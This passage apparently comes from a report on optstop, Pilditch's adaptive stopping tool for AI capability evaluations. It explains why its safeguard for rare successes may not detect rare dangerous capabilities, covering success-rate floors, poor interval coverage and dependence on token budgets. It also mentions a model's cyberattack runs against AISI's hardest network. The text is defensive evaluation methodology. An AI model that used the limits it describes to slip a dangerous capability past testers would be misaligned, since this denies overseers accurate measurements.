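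These are good results for measuring ordinary performance, but the safeguard for rare successes was not tested. It applies only when the estimated success rate is below 1%, and the weakest model in the nine settings succeeded about 5% of the time. When it applies, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ, so the true width must be less than one percentage point.

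Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on 2,000 simulated results with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With it, the software continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying by 10 or 50 instead used most of the 2,000 trials for little extra accuracy, so Pilditch lowered the default from 10 to five. The reason for choosing five is clear, but it concerns the number of trials and the accuracy of the estimate, not the harm a rare success might do.

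The simulation also started the safeguard below 10%, a more generous setting than the default of 1%. If the software had relied on an early estimate of 2.7%, the default safeguard might not have started in time.

A developer could not use optstop to show that a success rate is below one in a million. For pass-or-fail tests, the model that combines results across tasks sets a minimum success rate of about 0.25%, or 1 in 400, for each task. Pilditch includes this limit to keep the calculation stable. It hardly matters for a benchmark score, but a success rate of 1 in 400 gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. By the 3/N bound, even 2,000 failures in a row would show only that the rate is probably below 0.15%.

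A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In simulations where tasks varied moderately in difficulty, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch warns that they may contain it even less often when success rates are close to zero, as they often are at the start of a search for a dangerous capability.

Above all, the estimate applies only to the tools, instructions and computing budget used in the test. On the cyber tasks that models solved only with a larger token budget, optstop could have quickly estimated a low success rate at the smaller budget, and that estimate would have been correct for that budget. In the basic model, optstop helps decide how many repetitions to include in a unit of testing. It doesn't use π, c or L, and it cannot lower a floor caused by a poor method.

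Pilditch distinguishes this approach from rules such as Wald's test, which stop once the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough over another. A precision-based rule suits measuring how well a model performs. Deciding whether a dangerous capability is present is closer to what Wald's test is for, but a developer using it would have to choose a tolerable error rate, which again requires some view of the harm.

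Optstop may still help by freeing money for better elicitation, and Pilditch suggests using the savings to look for rare events. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168 a run. At that price, cutting 81% of 2,000 runs would save about $270,000. In the running example, that would pay for five more units of testing, which the developer could use for methods it had not yet tried.
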